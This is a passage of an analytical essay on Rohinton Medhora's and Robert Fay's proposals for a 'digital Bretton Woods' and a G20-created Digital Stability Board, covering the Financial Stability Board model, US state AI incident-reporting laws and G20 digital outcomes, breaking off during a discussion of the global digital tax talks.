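# Rohinton Medhora's calls for new international institutions to govern the digital economy

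## Why Medhora wants a Bretton Woods moment for digital technology

Rohinton Medhora is a Canadian economist who wants governments to agree on rules and institutions for data, artificial intelligence (AI) and online services, as 44 countries did for money and finance in 1944. He calls such an agreement a "Bretton Woods moment", after the New Hampshire resort where the 1944 delegates met. Medhora came to the subject from development economics. His 1988 doctorate at the University of Toronto assessed the costs and benefits of membership in the West African Monetary Union, according to the biographical entry *Rohinton P. Medhora*. He was later vice president of programs at Canada's International Development Research Centre and then, from 2012 to 2022, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. The World Trade Organization (WTO),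 in *Rohinton Medhora*, lists him as a professor of practice at McGill University in Montreal and chair of the board of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which funds economic research.

The Bretton Woods conference, which Medhora takes as his model, opened on 1 July 1944, about three weeks after D-Day (Hurowitz, 2019, *75 Years Later, the Bretton Woods Conference Still Matters*). Over three weeks, 730 delegates from the Allied countries agreed on a system of stable exchange rates that tied other currencies to the US dollar and the dollar to gold. They created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to lend to members that ran short of foreign currency, and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now part of the World Bank. They also let each government control the movement of capital across its borders, so that it could pursue full employment without money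 leaving the country. They left trade to later talks.

### The case for a settlement

Medhora wants a new Bretton Woods partly because platforms, the online services through which companies connect many users, sellers or advertisers, can operate almost everywhere at once, while parliaments and regulators make rules for their own territory. Medhora and Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official who ran CIGI's work on the digital economy, describe the result in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021) as a patchwork of domestic and regional regulation that is inadequate where it exists at all. They give the taxation of platforms and the content on social media as examples. They add that the COVID-19 pandemic raised the stakes by making people depend on these services for work, school and shopping.

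Some governments can act despite the mismatch. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any company that uses Europeans' personal data, wherever the company has its headquarters. The EU can extend its rules beyond its borders because its market is so large. If a small country tried the same, companies might withdraw their services.

The firms are also large, which Medhora attributes to the nature of their business. In *Navigating Global Governance in Today's Digital Economy*, an interview with Farhad Muhammad for the magazine Gulan, he explained that a company with more data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who generate more data for improving the product again. Medhora suggests that the result is a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards a single supplier, "or at best oligopoly". The dominant firm then collects rents, which are profits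 well above what it would need to stay in business.

He describes a mechanism here but gives no measurements. The strength of the cycle depends on how much each extra batch of data improves the product, which presumably differs between a search engine and a video-call service. His proposals are also more modest than his account of the problem. He would have governments tax monopoly rents, stop multinationals from shifting profits to tax havens, and allow data trusts, in which people pool personal data for a stated purpose and share the benefits. He says that if regulation slows innovation, that may not be bad, given the benefits people already enjoy and the harms they now face. Countries are already pursuing the tax reform he praises through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20, a forum of large advanced and emerging economies. The data cycle is therefore a good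 reason for tax and competition authorities to cooperate, but a reader could accept his whole account of it and still see no need for a new Bretton Woods.

The case for a Bretton Woods moment rests mostly on who writes the rules for digital technology. Fay and Medhora describe three "data realms", a term they take from the scholars Susan Aaronson and Patrick Leblond. In the American realm, companies come first. US trade agreements keep data flowing across borders, largely back to American firms, while safe-harbour provisions make it very hard to regulate what platforms carry. The EU, which has no national champions, relies on regulation, above all the GDPR, to restrain market power and protect individuals. China keeps its data at home behind the "great firewall", builds up its large firms, and wants to set technical standards that would spread its technology and values abroad.

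Everyone else must follow one of these realms or cope with conflicting rules from all of them. The three have roughly 2.2 billion of the world's eight billion or so people, so Fay and Medhora are right that most people live outside them. Writing again in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Global Solutions Journal* (2022), they attributed developing countries' limited say to a shortage of technical expertise, missing privacy and data laws, little access to the bodies that write technical standards, and the low priority that governments give to cooperation on the subject. Some of these problems are domestic, and a seat in an international institution would not give a country a privacy law or the staff to enforce it.

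Finally, Fay and Medhora argue that no existing organisation covers the field. The OECD works on digital taxation, the WTO works on digital trade, and the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) helps set standards for facial recognition. Several engineering bodies write AI standards without coordinating with one another. The Bretton Woods institutions "have their hands full" and could not cover the full range of issues even together. Fay and Medhora think reform would remain piecemeal if left to all these bodies, so they want a new one, the Digital Stability Board, to coordinate standards and policy. Fay proposed the board in 2019, and Medhora later joined him in developing the idea. The gap they describe is real, but it is a gap in coordination, and a standing arrangement among the existing bodies might fill some of it.

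### From ethics for algorithms to a digital Bretton Woods

In 2017, according to *Rohinton P. Medhora*, Medhora called for a Bretton Woods moment in his epilogue to CIGI's *New Thinking on Innovation*, a collection of essays largely about Canadian policy. He wanted a consensus that an economy driven by technology should serve the global good.

In October 2018, Medhora turned to AI in an essay for the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series. He opened with a recruitment tool that Amazon had just abandoned, which the company had trained on ten years of job applications. Because Amazon's workforce was mostly male, the software learned to mark down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and technical fixes did not solve the problem. Medhora concluded that algorithms carry the biases of history and of their designers, and that they need an ethics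 regime like the one that governs states and people.

The essay also covers tax and development. On tax, Medhora argued that multinationals own most of the valuable intellectual property, so without a strong public response the gap between rich and poor will widen, among countries and within them. His argument about development does not appear in the later briefs with Fay. Countries have grown rich by moving large numbers of workers into simple manufacturing and then moving up to more valuable products, he argued, and AI may close that route to the next generation of poor countries. He called the search for another route the defining economic, social and security issue of the age. He expected AI to be hard to regulate. Instead of calling for a grand conference, he recommended splitting the problem into manageable parts while countries reformed their own pensions, safety nets and schools.

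A month later, speaking at an IMF forum in Washington on 20 November 2018, Jim Balsillie called for the grand conference. Balsillie, once co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, founded CIGI and through it helped to start INET, as INET's Rob Johnson recalled when interviewing Medhora. Balsillie's *Why We Need a Second Bretton Woods Gathering* (2018) contrasts an economy of goods with one of intangible assets such as patents, software and data. Opening markets to goods brings more producers into competition, but opening them to digital products can let the leading firm take the whole market, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Balsillie put intangibles at 16% of the value of the S&P 500 companies in 1976 and almost 90% in 2018. Trade agreements that protect such assets therefore favour whoever already owns them, and he called these deals "asset value protection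 agreements", a term borrowed from the economist Dan Ciuriak.

Balsillie described the same three rival systems, American, European and Chinese, and said nobody had yet set out a convincing strategy for small open economies or developing ones. He wanted the IMF to call its members together, while Fay and Medhora later looked to the G20. The three men agree closely on the diagnosis, but their agreement carries less weight because Balsillie founded CIGI, the think tank where Fay and Medhora worked, and Ciuriak had written about asset value protection agreements in its 2017 collection.

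Medhora called for a new settlement on 17 April 2020 in *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*, a Project Syndicate article he wrote with Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill's Max Bell School. A few months into the pandemic, governments were underwriting businesses and regulating personal behaviour on a previously unthinkable scale, and the IMF and World Bank faced demands to abandon their rules. Medhora and Owen saw the upheaval as a chance to plan new institutions, as the Allies had done during the Second World War. Others cited the same precedent, including the journalist Edmund Conway, who thought that repairing the World Health Organization would itself take "something like a Bretton Woods for health" (*Bretton Woods*).

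Medhora and Owen proposed starting with a statement on technology and society modeled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Medhora explained the analogy in Gateway House's *Digital governance, the way forward for global economy* (2020), an interview with an Indian foreign policy think tank. Technology grows out of a society, he said, so the values that guide the rest of the economy should also guide how people build robots and design machine-learning algorithms. No country can manage this alone, because technology crosses borders and everyone uses everyone else's. States do not obey every article of the Universal Declaration, but legislators can draw on it, and critics can use it to name, shame and eventually punish offenders. He wanted at least all the major scientific powers to abide by the new principles.

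In their 2022 Global Solutions Initiative article, Fay and Medhora suggested sources for the statement's wording. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration already protects privacy, though digital technology raises a wider set of issues. The OECD and UNESCO had worked on the ethics of new technologies, and the G20 had adopted much of that work. Fay and Medhora wanted one more revision to include the concerns of emerging and developing countries. The finished statement would be the "preamble" to a system of governance.

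The human rights precedent is slower and weaker than this suggests. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Universal Declaration in the UN General Assembly and eight abstained, but no state signed it and it created no binding obligations. Two binding covenants followed in 1966 and took effect ten years later. China, one of the three data realms, has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States, another of the three, has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Still, drafters of constitutions and laws in many countries have borrowed from the declaration, and Medhora mainly wants that sort of influence.

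### How well 1944 serves as a model

Medhora and Owen credit the 1944 conference with a model of governance that lasted more than 70 years. Whether it lasted that long depends on what one means by Bretton Woods. Conway says the system lasted only until the 1970s, when the dollar's link to gold ended. According to a history from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the first major study concluded that the system was dead by 1949, while a leading scholar today thinks it did not begin until the late 1950s, when Western European countries made their currencies convertible again. The figure of 70 years fits the IMF and the World Bank, which survived but took on roles their founders had not envisaged.

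The circumstances also differed in ways the Carnegie Endowment calls "glaring". In 1944 the most destructive war in history was nearing its end. The United States had no economic equal and could dictate many of the terms. The delegates had one overriding problem, the economic instability and mass unemployment of the years before the war, whereas Medhora's digital agenda runs from privacy and monopoly to disinformation and tax. Even with those advantages, the settlement was piecemeal. Opposition in the US Congress and the British parliament blocked a planned International Trade Organization, and the Soviet Union joined the negotiations but never ratified the result. When Europe ran short of foreign currency in 1947, the IMF held back, and the United States stepped in with the Marshall Plan.

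The Carnegie Endowment concludes from this history that reformers should seek a common purpose across many institutions and worry less about how those institutions are arranged. This advice is hard to reconcile with proposals for a single new body at the centre. Medhora's position fits better with another of Carnegie's lessons, that postwar cooperation depended on leaving governments free to run their own economies. He and Fay likewise reject a "one-size-fits-all" approach to data.

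Civil society groups have a more basic objection. They say the 1944 Bretton Woods conference was unjust because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no independent government to send delegates. In *A new Bretton Woods for whom?*, a 2022 article from the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and World Bank, the legal scholar Celine Tan traces the two institutions' governance to colonialism and imperialism. The historian Jamie Martin calls structural adjustment, the economic reforms that the lenders demanded of borrowing countries, a "direct descendant" of empire. Farwa Sial of Eurodad, a Belgium-based civil society organisation, would rather negotiate new rules at a UN summit, where every country could take part.

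These critics were responding to the US Treasury's talk of a new Bretton Woods for finance, not to Medhora. Their complaint is much the same as his about the data realms, that a few powers write the rules and everyone else has to live with them. But his remedy is a new Bretton Woods, and they consider the original a prime example of the problem. In partial defence of the 1944 negotiators, the Carnegie Endowment notes that they worked hard to prevent a return to trading blocs built around empires. The postcolonial states were not satisfied, and by the 1970s they were demanding a New International Economic Order.

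Fay and Medhora argued in the 2022 article that different countries could lead this time. Indonesia, India and Brazil were due to chair the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2024. Together, the three countries have about a quarter of the world's people, most of them in India, and Fay and Medhora thought this alone gave them a compelling reason to lead. Medhora had made a similar suggestion to Gateway House in 2020, when he described India and Canada as neutral third parties, strong countries that are not superpowers and that suffer most without common rules.

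This partly answers the charge of injustice, although most countries have no seat of their own in the G20. It does less to address the problem of power. The United States could shape the 1944 settlement because the other countries needed its dollars and goods. Indonesia, India and Brazil could offer platforms access to very large markets, but the major technology firms, as Fay and Medhora point out, are in the United States and China.

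## How the Digital Stability Board would work

Fay modelled the Digital Stability Board on the Financial Stability Board, both in his 2019 plan and in the 2021 and 2022 versions he wrote with Medhora. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use the Financial Stability Board to coordinate their rules for banks, insurers and markets.

### The financial model

The Financial Stability Board grew out of the weaker Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999 so that officials from the main financial centres could exchange information about risks. Fay and Medhora describe the Forum as a "talk shop" with few members, whose recommendations no country had to follow. After the financial crisis struck, the Forum was relaunched as the Financial Stability Board, which announced the change on 2 April 2009, at the end of the G20's London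 summit (Financial Stability Board 2009). The rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission would join, and the Board would have a broader mandate and a larger staff in Basel. Its chair, Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, said in *Re-establishment of the FSF as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) that the relaunch would mark a change and signal a more prominent role. G20 leaders endorsed the Board's charter in Pittsburgh that September (Financial Stability Board 2009).

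Members also promised to implement international financial standards and undergo regular peer reviews, which draw on published IMF and World Bank assessments of countries' financial systems. These promises are political, as the Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty. Its publications, including the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), still carry a notice that its decisions are not binding.

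The plenary, an assembly of the members, makes those decisions. According to Fay's essay in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), it had 73 representatives in 2019: 59 from 25 jurisdictions, six from four international financial institutions, and eight from six standard-setting, regulatory, supervisory and central bank bodies. Countries send central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers. Under the 2009 rules, countries with larger economies and more financial activity get more seats.

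The work runs in a three-stage cycle. Officials first look for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system. They then develop policy with the bodies that write standards for banking, insurance and securities. Finally, they monitor whether members have put the policy into effect. Each stage has several working groups, which can include non-member countries and organisations.

Fay and Medhora credit much of the Financial Stability Board's success to its multistakeholder forums, which they say include civil society. That description fits the board's working groups better than its plenary, where the 2009 rules seat only officials from governments and international bodies. The people who negotiated the new banking rules mostly had similar jobs and training, but a board for the digital economy would also have to bring in competition lawyers, election officials, engineers and free-speech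 groups.

### From the G20's mandate to the annual report

In the 2021 version, G20 leaders would create the board and set its overall objectives. The 2022 version, in the Global Solutions Initiative's journal, adds a high-level action plan. The G20's Digital Economy Working Group, a standing group of officials, would draft the plan, and the leaders would approve it and give it to the board to carry out.

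The board's plenary would meet once a year, perhaps more often while it was being set up, to choose priorities, oversee the work and decide on desired outcomes. Working groups of governments, regulators, standard setters, civil society and the platforms would do most of the work. They would report to the plenary and, through it, to the G20 leaders. Fay and Medhora imagine an authoritative annual publication on digital risks and opportunities, like those of the IMF or the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

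They gave the board five functions in 2021:

1. Coordinate standards, regulations, principles and policies for data and AI, in areas that include privacy, ethics, competition, disinformation and the integrity of elections.
2. Monitor whether countries and platforms follow them, partly through OECD peer reviews, IMF and World Bank country assessments, and the WTO's work on digital trade.
3. Assess risks that need an international response, including the unintended effects of new regulation.
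4. Try out new ways of regulating in "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of a kind that financial regulators already use.
5. Pass the results to other organisations, and to countries that lack the capacity to do the work themselves.

The second function is the most ambitious, because the platforms would undergo peer review along with countries. At the Financial Stability Board, member jurisdictions agree to be reviewed. But Google and Facebook would not be members of the new board's plenary, at least in Fay's 2019 version, which reserves it for officials. Fay and Medhora do not explain whether the "peers" would be government inspectors, rival companies or someone else. Nor do they list any duties that countries would accept on joining. This is surprising, because their main complaint about the old Forum was that nobody had to act on its recommendations.

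They also leave open how many seats each country would get. If the board followed the Financial Stability Board's rule, the United States and China would presumably have the largest delegations, and countries outside the data realms would have less of a voice than Medhora wants. An article for the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, repeats Fay's 2019 list of functions and adds that the board should ensure that developing countries are part of the discussions, though that would be worth less to them than a seat in the plenary.

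Fay suggested in 2019 that member countries fund the board, with help from voluntary donations and the time participants give to its working groups. Platforms would be among those participants, and he set no limit on what they could contribute.

### Why standards come first

Fay and Medhora would have the board begin by coordinating technical standards. Michel Girard explains in the 2019 CIGI collection that a standard is a specification written so that an outsider can test whether a product meets it. A standard for a hiring algorithm, for instance, might specify how to measure whether it treats men and women differently. Laws usually lag behind technology, and standards and other soft law can fill the gap. Legislators often write the standards into regulations later, and diplomats refer to them in treaties. Coordinating standards is probably the most promising way for a board that cannot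 legislate to influence law.

Girard counts more than 330,000 international standards and thousands of standards organisations. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission already covers big data, AI and privacy. In 2019 Fay said he did not want to reinvent such work. The board would first list what everyone was doing, then look for overlaps, disagreements and gaps. By 2021 he and Medhora had gone further and proposed a Digital Standards Working Group that would itself set harmonised standards. Existing bodies might well see it as a competitor. They seem more likely to accept the arrangement used in finance, where standard setters report to the Financial Stability Board on their work but keep their independence.

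### Access to data and algorithms

Assessing risks would be harder than coordinating standards. Fay and Medhora say it requires access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Outsiders can find disinformation, for example, but to learn whether a platform's ranking system spreads it, an assessor needs to know what the system showed to whom, and why. Fay and Medhora expect the platforms to resist, but argue that regulators already have comparable access in finance and pharmaceuticals.

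The comparison with banking supports giving access to regulators more than to the board. A bank opens its books to a supervisor because national law requires it to. Without a treaty, the board could not compel anyone to share information, so it would depend on what its members' regulators could obtain and were willing to share. Many countries have no regulator that can compel platforms to disclose information, and the companies' home governments might object to sharing it abroad.

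### Room for national differences

Fay proposed from the start that principles and standards should apply globally but leave room for national values and customs. He and Medhora have kept to this, though they do not say which matters would have common standards and which would be left to each country. Taylor Owen, who edited the 2019 collection, suggests a division in his introduction. He leaves the moderation of online content to individual countries, which can learn from one another's experiments. He wants governments to coordinate on the transparency of online advertising so that they can use their combined market power, and to collaborate closely on AI standards and apply them uniformly.

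Owen's division is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the board's remit, which includes social media content and disinformation. Governments disagree more about speech than about almost anything else in that remit. The board could perhaps agree on how platforms should report the content they remove, and let each country decide what must come down.

### How the design changed

The three versions differ in who would launch the board and in what it could do.

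| Version | Author | Launching body | Functions | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fay | International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of legislators from 11 countries | Coordinate standards and policy; monitor developments and advise; assess vulnerabilities; inform other organisations | None stated beyond coordination and advice |
| 2021 | Fay and Medhora | G20 | Much the same, plus monitoring of implementation and trials of new regulation | Peer review of platforms; access to their data and algorithms for risk assessments |
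| 2022 | Fay and Medhora | G20, under Indonesia, India and Brazil | Carry out a G20 action plan, starting with standards; share best practices; keep a database; publish an annual report | No imposed policies at first; a treaty-based body possibly later |

The stronger powers appeared only after Medhora became a co-author, but they may not have been his idea. Both joint briefs also cite a 2021 book chapter that Fay wrote alone.

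By 2022 the proposal looked milder. Fay and Medhora wrote that the board, at least in its early forms, would not impose specific policies on the world, "assuming this were even possible". It would rely on good examples and good information until countries were willing to adopt common rules. They did not mention peer review of platforms or access to algorithms, though perhaps only for brevity. They thought a treaty might eventually follow, as they expected in finance, where the Financial Stability Forum had become the Financial Stability Board and would "at some point" become a treaty-based institution. The Financial Stability Board still has no treaty seventeen years after its creation, so the precedent suggests that a digital board would remain voluntary for a long time.

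The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) in Brussels published a similar proposal in November 2022. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the WTO, and Bruno Liebhaberg, CERRE's founder, led the year-long project behind it, which had some 30 contributors from Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere. *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* recommended that the G20 establish a Digital Stability Board that would report to it. Governments, regulators, industry, think tanks and non-governmental organisations would have representatives on the board. It would track business practices, technology and regulation, and outline policy priorities and options.

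Lamy and Liebhaberg want rules to converge as far as possible, and want to "organise co-existence" where countries have legitimate reasons to differ. Their board would mostly watch and advise, so it is closer to Fay and Medhora's 2022 version than to their 2021 one. Companies would have a place on the board itself, whereas Fay would put them in working groups. CERRE later called the body the "Global Digital Board" in *Global digital governance*, which announced a second phase of the project covering AI and cross-border data flows.

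### An illustration: reporting serious AI incidents

The reporting of serious AI incidents shows how the parts might fit together, though the example does not come from Fay or Medhora. New York and California both require developers of the largest AI models to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. It also has a 24-hour rule for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier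 Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and an official bill analysis for the California Legislature, which adds that the limit is 24 hours for an imminent threat.

Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is hurt, and the developer discovers this at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027. If the danger has passed, the developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 March but could wait until 16 March to report to California.

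To take up the problem, G20 leaders would add incident reporting to the board's action plan, and the plenary would assign it to a working group. The US delegates would come from the federal government, but the two laws are state laws. The working group would therefore need officials from New York and California, alongside AI developers, standard setters and regulators from other countries.

The group would begin by comparing the laws, which already have a lot in common. The California text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires the same four items as New York's, so a developer could send both states the same report. The items are the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

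The group would have more trouble finding out what went wrong in actual incidents. California's reports are not available through public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) reported, and companies may have removed trade secrets from the copies that legislators and the governor receive. New York also exempts its reports from public disclosure. Its officials may share them with "other governmental entities", but it is unclear whether an international board would count as one. The board would probably have to start with the states' annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. New York will publish only anonymised totals and other general information about incidents.

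For the next step, developing policy, the board could copy the Financial Stability Board's format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms. The format is a practical way to combine a common standard with national variation. It defines 87 items of information, including the time of the incident, its causes and the lessons learned. Authorities that fully adopt it must use 48 of the items and can choose among the other 39. They may translate or rename items, provided the meaning stays the same.

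However, the financial format does not set common deadlines or say which incidents firms must report. New York's and California's rules differ mainly in their deadlines, so a board that followed the precedent exactly would not remove that difference. The format would be more useful for countries whose forms differ more, and for adding detail, since neither state's four items include the cause of an incident or the lessons from it. The board could also recommend reporting in stages, as the financial format allows. A developer would send a brief notice within 72 hours and a fuller account by the fifteenth day. New York already lets developers amend their first report, so a company could do this now without an international board.

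Before recommending the format, the Digital Stability Board could use its sandbox function to test it on invented incidents. The Financial Stability Board tested its own format on a range of incident types and scenarios. The Digital Stability Board would then monitor which governments had adopted its format. Financial authorities can adopt all, part or none of the Financial Stability Board's format, and that board does not collect the incident reports. Under the 2021 design, the Digital Stability Board might also review whether the companies were reporting as they should. Under the 2022 design, it would more likely publish its findings in its database and annual report, and tell the G20 leaders how many countries had taken part.

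The financial precedent also suggests how quickly a Digital Stability Board might work. The Financial Stability Board began warning about cyber incidents in 2017, recommended more consistent reporting in 2023 and published the reporting format in April 2025, after 18 months of work with industry. It plans to review firms' and authorities' experience with the format in 2027.

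## What the G20 and the G7 were meant to do, and what they did

Fay first hoped that parliamentarians would launch the Digital Stability Board. In *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019), he called the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy a "natural springboard" for it. The committee brought together legislators from 11 countries, with more than 400 million citizens in total, to examine how platforms behave and spread false news. Fay thought its mix of large and small countries, with different cultures and institutions, made it ideal. He repeated the case in *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, published in The Irish Times the week the committee met in Dublin.

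Fay still favoured the committee a year later, when he addressed a UN trade and development meeting in Geneva. By then legislators from 19 countries had attended its sessions, according to Fay (2020), in *Speaking points at UNCTAD*. The countries included the United States, Brazil, Singapore and Morocco, but not China, India or Indonesia. A more basic weakness of the committee as a launching body was that legislators can question company executives and draft laws at home, but usually cannot commit their governments to join an international organisation. Fay wanted the board's plenary to include government officials, who answer to ministers.

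### The turn to the G20

By September 2021 Fay was writing with Medhora, and they had turned to the G20. Its leaders had already created the Financial Stability Board, so they had experience of giving a new organisation a mandate and setting its priorities. The G20 also includes emerging powers and takes on what Fay and Medhora called "knotty" issues that cut across existing organisations.

The G20 had also begun work on the subject. During Japan's presidency in 2019, its leaders adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's and took up "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as people can rely on protections for privacy, security and intellectual property. Fay and Medhora wanted the G20 to bring this work together under the board.

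These precedents are weaker than they look. The AI principles are voluntary, so governments gave up little by adopting them. Data flows were more divisive. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a declaration launching digital trade talks under the slogan "free flow with trust". Three years later, Fay and Medhora were counting on India and Indonesia to lead.

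### A plan for three presidencies

The country that holds the G20 presidency sets the year's objectives. In their 2022 article for the Global Solutions Initiative, Fay and Medhora noted that three emerging powers, Indonesia, India and Brazil, would hold the presidency in succession for the first time. Over those three years, the three countries would have to steer the action plan from the Digital Economy Working Group to the leaders and persuade the leaders to create the board.

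Fay and Medhora acknowledged the G20's faults. Priorities can change with each presidency, and each new presidency inherits so many streams of work that it struggles to start another and make progress within a year. The working groups mirror government ministries, so they make decisions separately, even though a rule on data flows may also affect health, trade and privacy. They also tend to produce papers instead of results.

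Three successive presidencies with similar interests might have eased the first problem. The plan did less about the others, because it gave the first and most important task to a working group that Fay and Medhora had just criticised. Under its mandate, the group is to avoid duplicating the work of other G20 bodies, a rule they feared would reinforce the silos. The mandate also recognises the value of outside participants but does not require their involvement. Fay and Medhora wanted the group to oversee cooperation among all the working groups, but officials from digital ministries would probably have struggled to direct groups run by finance and trade ministries.

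The article was also poorly timed, appearing in March 2022, a few months into Indonesia's G20 presidency and just after Russia, another member, invaded Ukraine.

By the end of that year Medhora sounded less hopeful. In an essay for an Observer Research Foundation volume on India's G20 presidency, he and Paul Samson, his successor as president of CIGI, called the G20 "in disarray" and its digital outcomes "marginal". They proposed the board again, along with smaller steps that India could take at once, such as trials of pooled health data and wider use of electronic signatures in contracts. They also suggested that G20 members join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a pact among Chile, New Zealand and Singapore that covers digital trade and trusted data flows. They expected some progress with or without the G20.

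### What each presidency produced

No G20 presidency from 2022 to 2025 created a Digital Stability Board. The fullest comparison of their work, Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), describes dozens of frameworks, toolkits and sets of principles but does not mention the board. Researchers at Stellenbosch University and their partners in Munich used AI tools to help draft it.

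| Presidency | Data and digital services | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2022 | Dialogue on data flows; exploration of model contract clauses for sending data abroad | One emerging technology among several |
| India, 2023 | Agreed framework for digital public infrastructure; online repository of examples | Renewed support for the 2019 principles, linked to the UN's development goals |
| Brazil, 2024 | Principles for digital identity; guidance on data sharing; measures of connection quality | Toolkit for assessing countries' readiness; recommendations written with UNESCO |
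| South Africa, 2025 | Data priorities for equitable AI; guidelines on access to data for small firms and researchers | Dedicated task force; AI for Africa Initiative; policy assistance facility at UNESCO |
| United States, 2026 | Summit due in mid-December | Opposition to new oversight bodies |

Under Indonesia's presidency, the G20 digital ministers' meeting in September 2022 produced only a chair's summary, which Medhora and Samson considered weaker than a joint statement. But in Bali that November, G20 leaders agreed on a declaration that recognised the importance of cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure and digital skills. The Diplomat (2023) described this as a hard-won result in a turbulent year.

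India's main achievement was an agreed definition of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, built on open standards, that give people access to public and private services. India had its own model, the "India Stack" of digital identity, payments and other services. It also proposed a One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme to help poorer countries pay for and build such systems.

Brazil came closest to the board's subject matter. Its digital ministers' meeting adopted a declaration on digital inclusion on 13 September 2024, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs*. In Rio two months later, the leaders called on platforms to be transparent and accountable. They did not set up a body to check whether platforms complied, which was meant to be the board's role.

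South Africa concentrated on access. Its AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform for widening access to computing power, skilled people and representative data. UNESCO set up the policy assistance facility, which helps countries write AI policies. This resembles the work the board was meant to do for countries with little capacity of their own, and it did not need a new institution.

Fay and Medhora were right that emerging powers could change the G20's agenda. Digital public infrastructure went from a background idea in 2022 to a central topic in 2023. But these governments mostly used their presidencies to help people get connected and to build public services, and did much less to write common rules for the platforms. Fay and Medhora were also right about continuity. Indonesia promoted "people-centred" connectivity, Brazil "universal and meaningful" connectivity, and South Africa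 "universal and equitable" inclusion. These aims overlap, but each presidency produced its own papers.

The United States then took over the G20 presidency and changed direction. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that, according to a White House official, Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A Digital Stability Board would be such a body, and because the G20 works by consensus, one determined member can block it. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that sources had told the South China Morning Post that the United States had also hollowed out the wider agenda. In Berlin, *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026) described the American presidency as "disruptive".

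The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Technology is one of three themes in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), alongside growth and energy.

### Medhora's 2024 proposal: data solidarity

In 2024, during Brazil's G20 presidency, Medhora and his co-authors wrote a brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank network that advised the presidency. They discussed the content of the rules and left out the board. They observed that the G20 had never told its members how to design data laws that build trust and balance benefits against risks. They recommended "data solidarity", a concept that Barbara Prainsack and colleagues had set out in 2022.

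Most data laws set protections by the type of data, so health records, for example, get stricter protection than shopping records. Under data solidarity, regulators would look mainly at how data is used, asking who benefits, who bears the burdens, and whether the use creates significant public value. To pass, a use must clearly benefit many people, society as a whole or future generations, and be unlikely to cause anyone undue harm.

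Governments would then support valuable uses of data with money or lighter regulation. They would ban uses that have little public value and pose unacceptable risks, and give people harmed by data use somewhere to turn for help. They would also return part of the commercial profit from data to the public through taxes or benefit-sharing agreements.

Suppose three organisations want the same collection of hospital scans. A university training a tumour-detection tool might get public funding. A company planning to sell such a tool might also get access, but would pay back some of its profit. An advertiser that wants to find and target sick people would be refused access. A law based only on the type of data might treat all three alike.

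The brief proposes starting with health, where the potential gains and risks are high, and running a trial across several countries. It also calls for young people and other groups at risk to take part in making the rules. Starting with one sector is more practical than asking the G20 to govern the whole digital economy at once.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as public value. The authors point to an online assessment tool, available since 2023, but a tool cannot settle political disagreements. A government could argue that mass surveillance benefits society as a whole, while its critics would call it an undue harm. The authors also give surveillance advertising as an example of what to ban. The United States would be unlikely to agree, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising that relies heavily on personal data. Data solidarity does not appear among Brazil's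 results in the Policy Innovation Lab comparison.

### The digital tax talks as a test

Medhora and Samson cited the 2021 global tax agreement as proof that a concerted effort can produce gains. The agreement is a good test of what a G20 mandate can achieve, because the G20 backed the talks for years and the OECD staffed them.

The negotiators wanted to fix two problems. A platform can earn a great deal in a country but pay little tax there because it has no office in the country. It can also book its profits in a tax haven. In June 2019, G20 finance ministers meeting in Fukuoka supported a solution with two "pillars", and observers expected common rules by 2020, as Digital Watch (2019) reported. Pillar one would let countries tax part of a company's profits if it sells there, even if it has no physical presence. Pillar two would set a global minimum tax.

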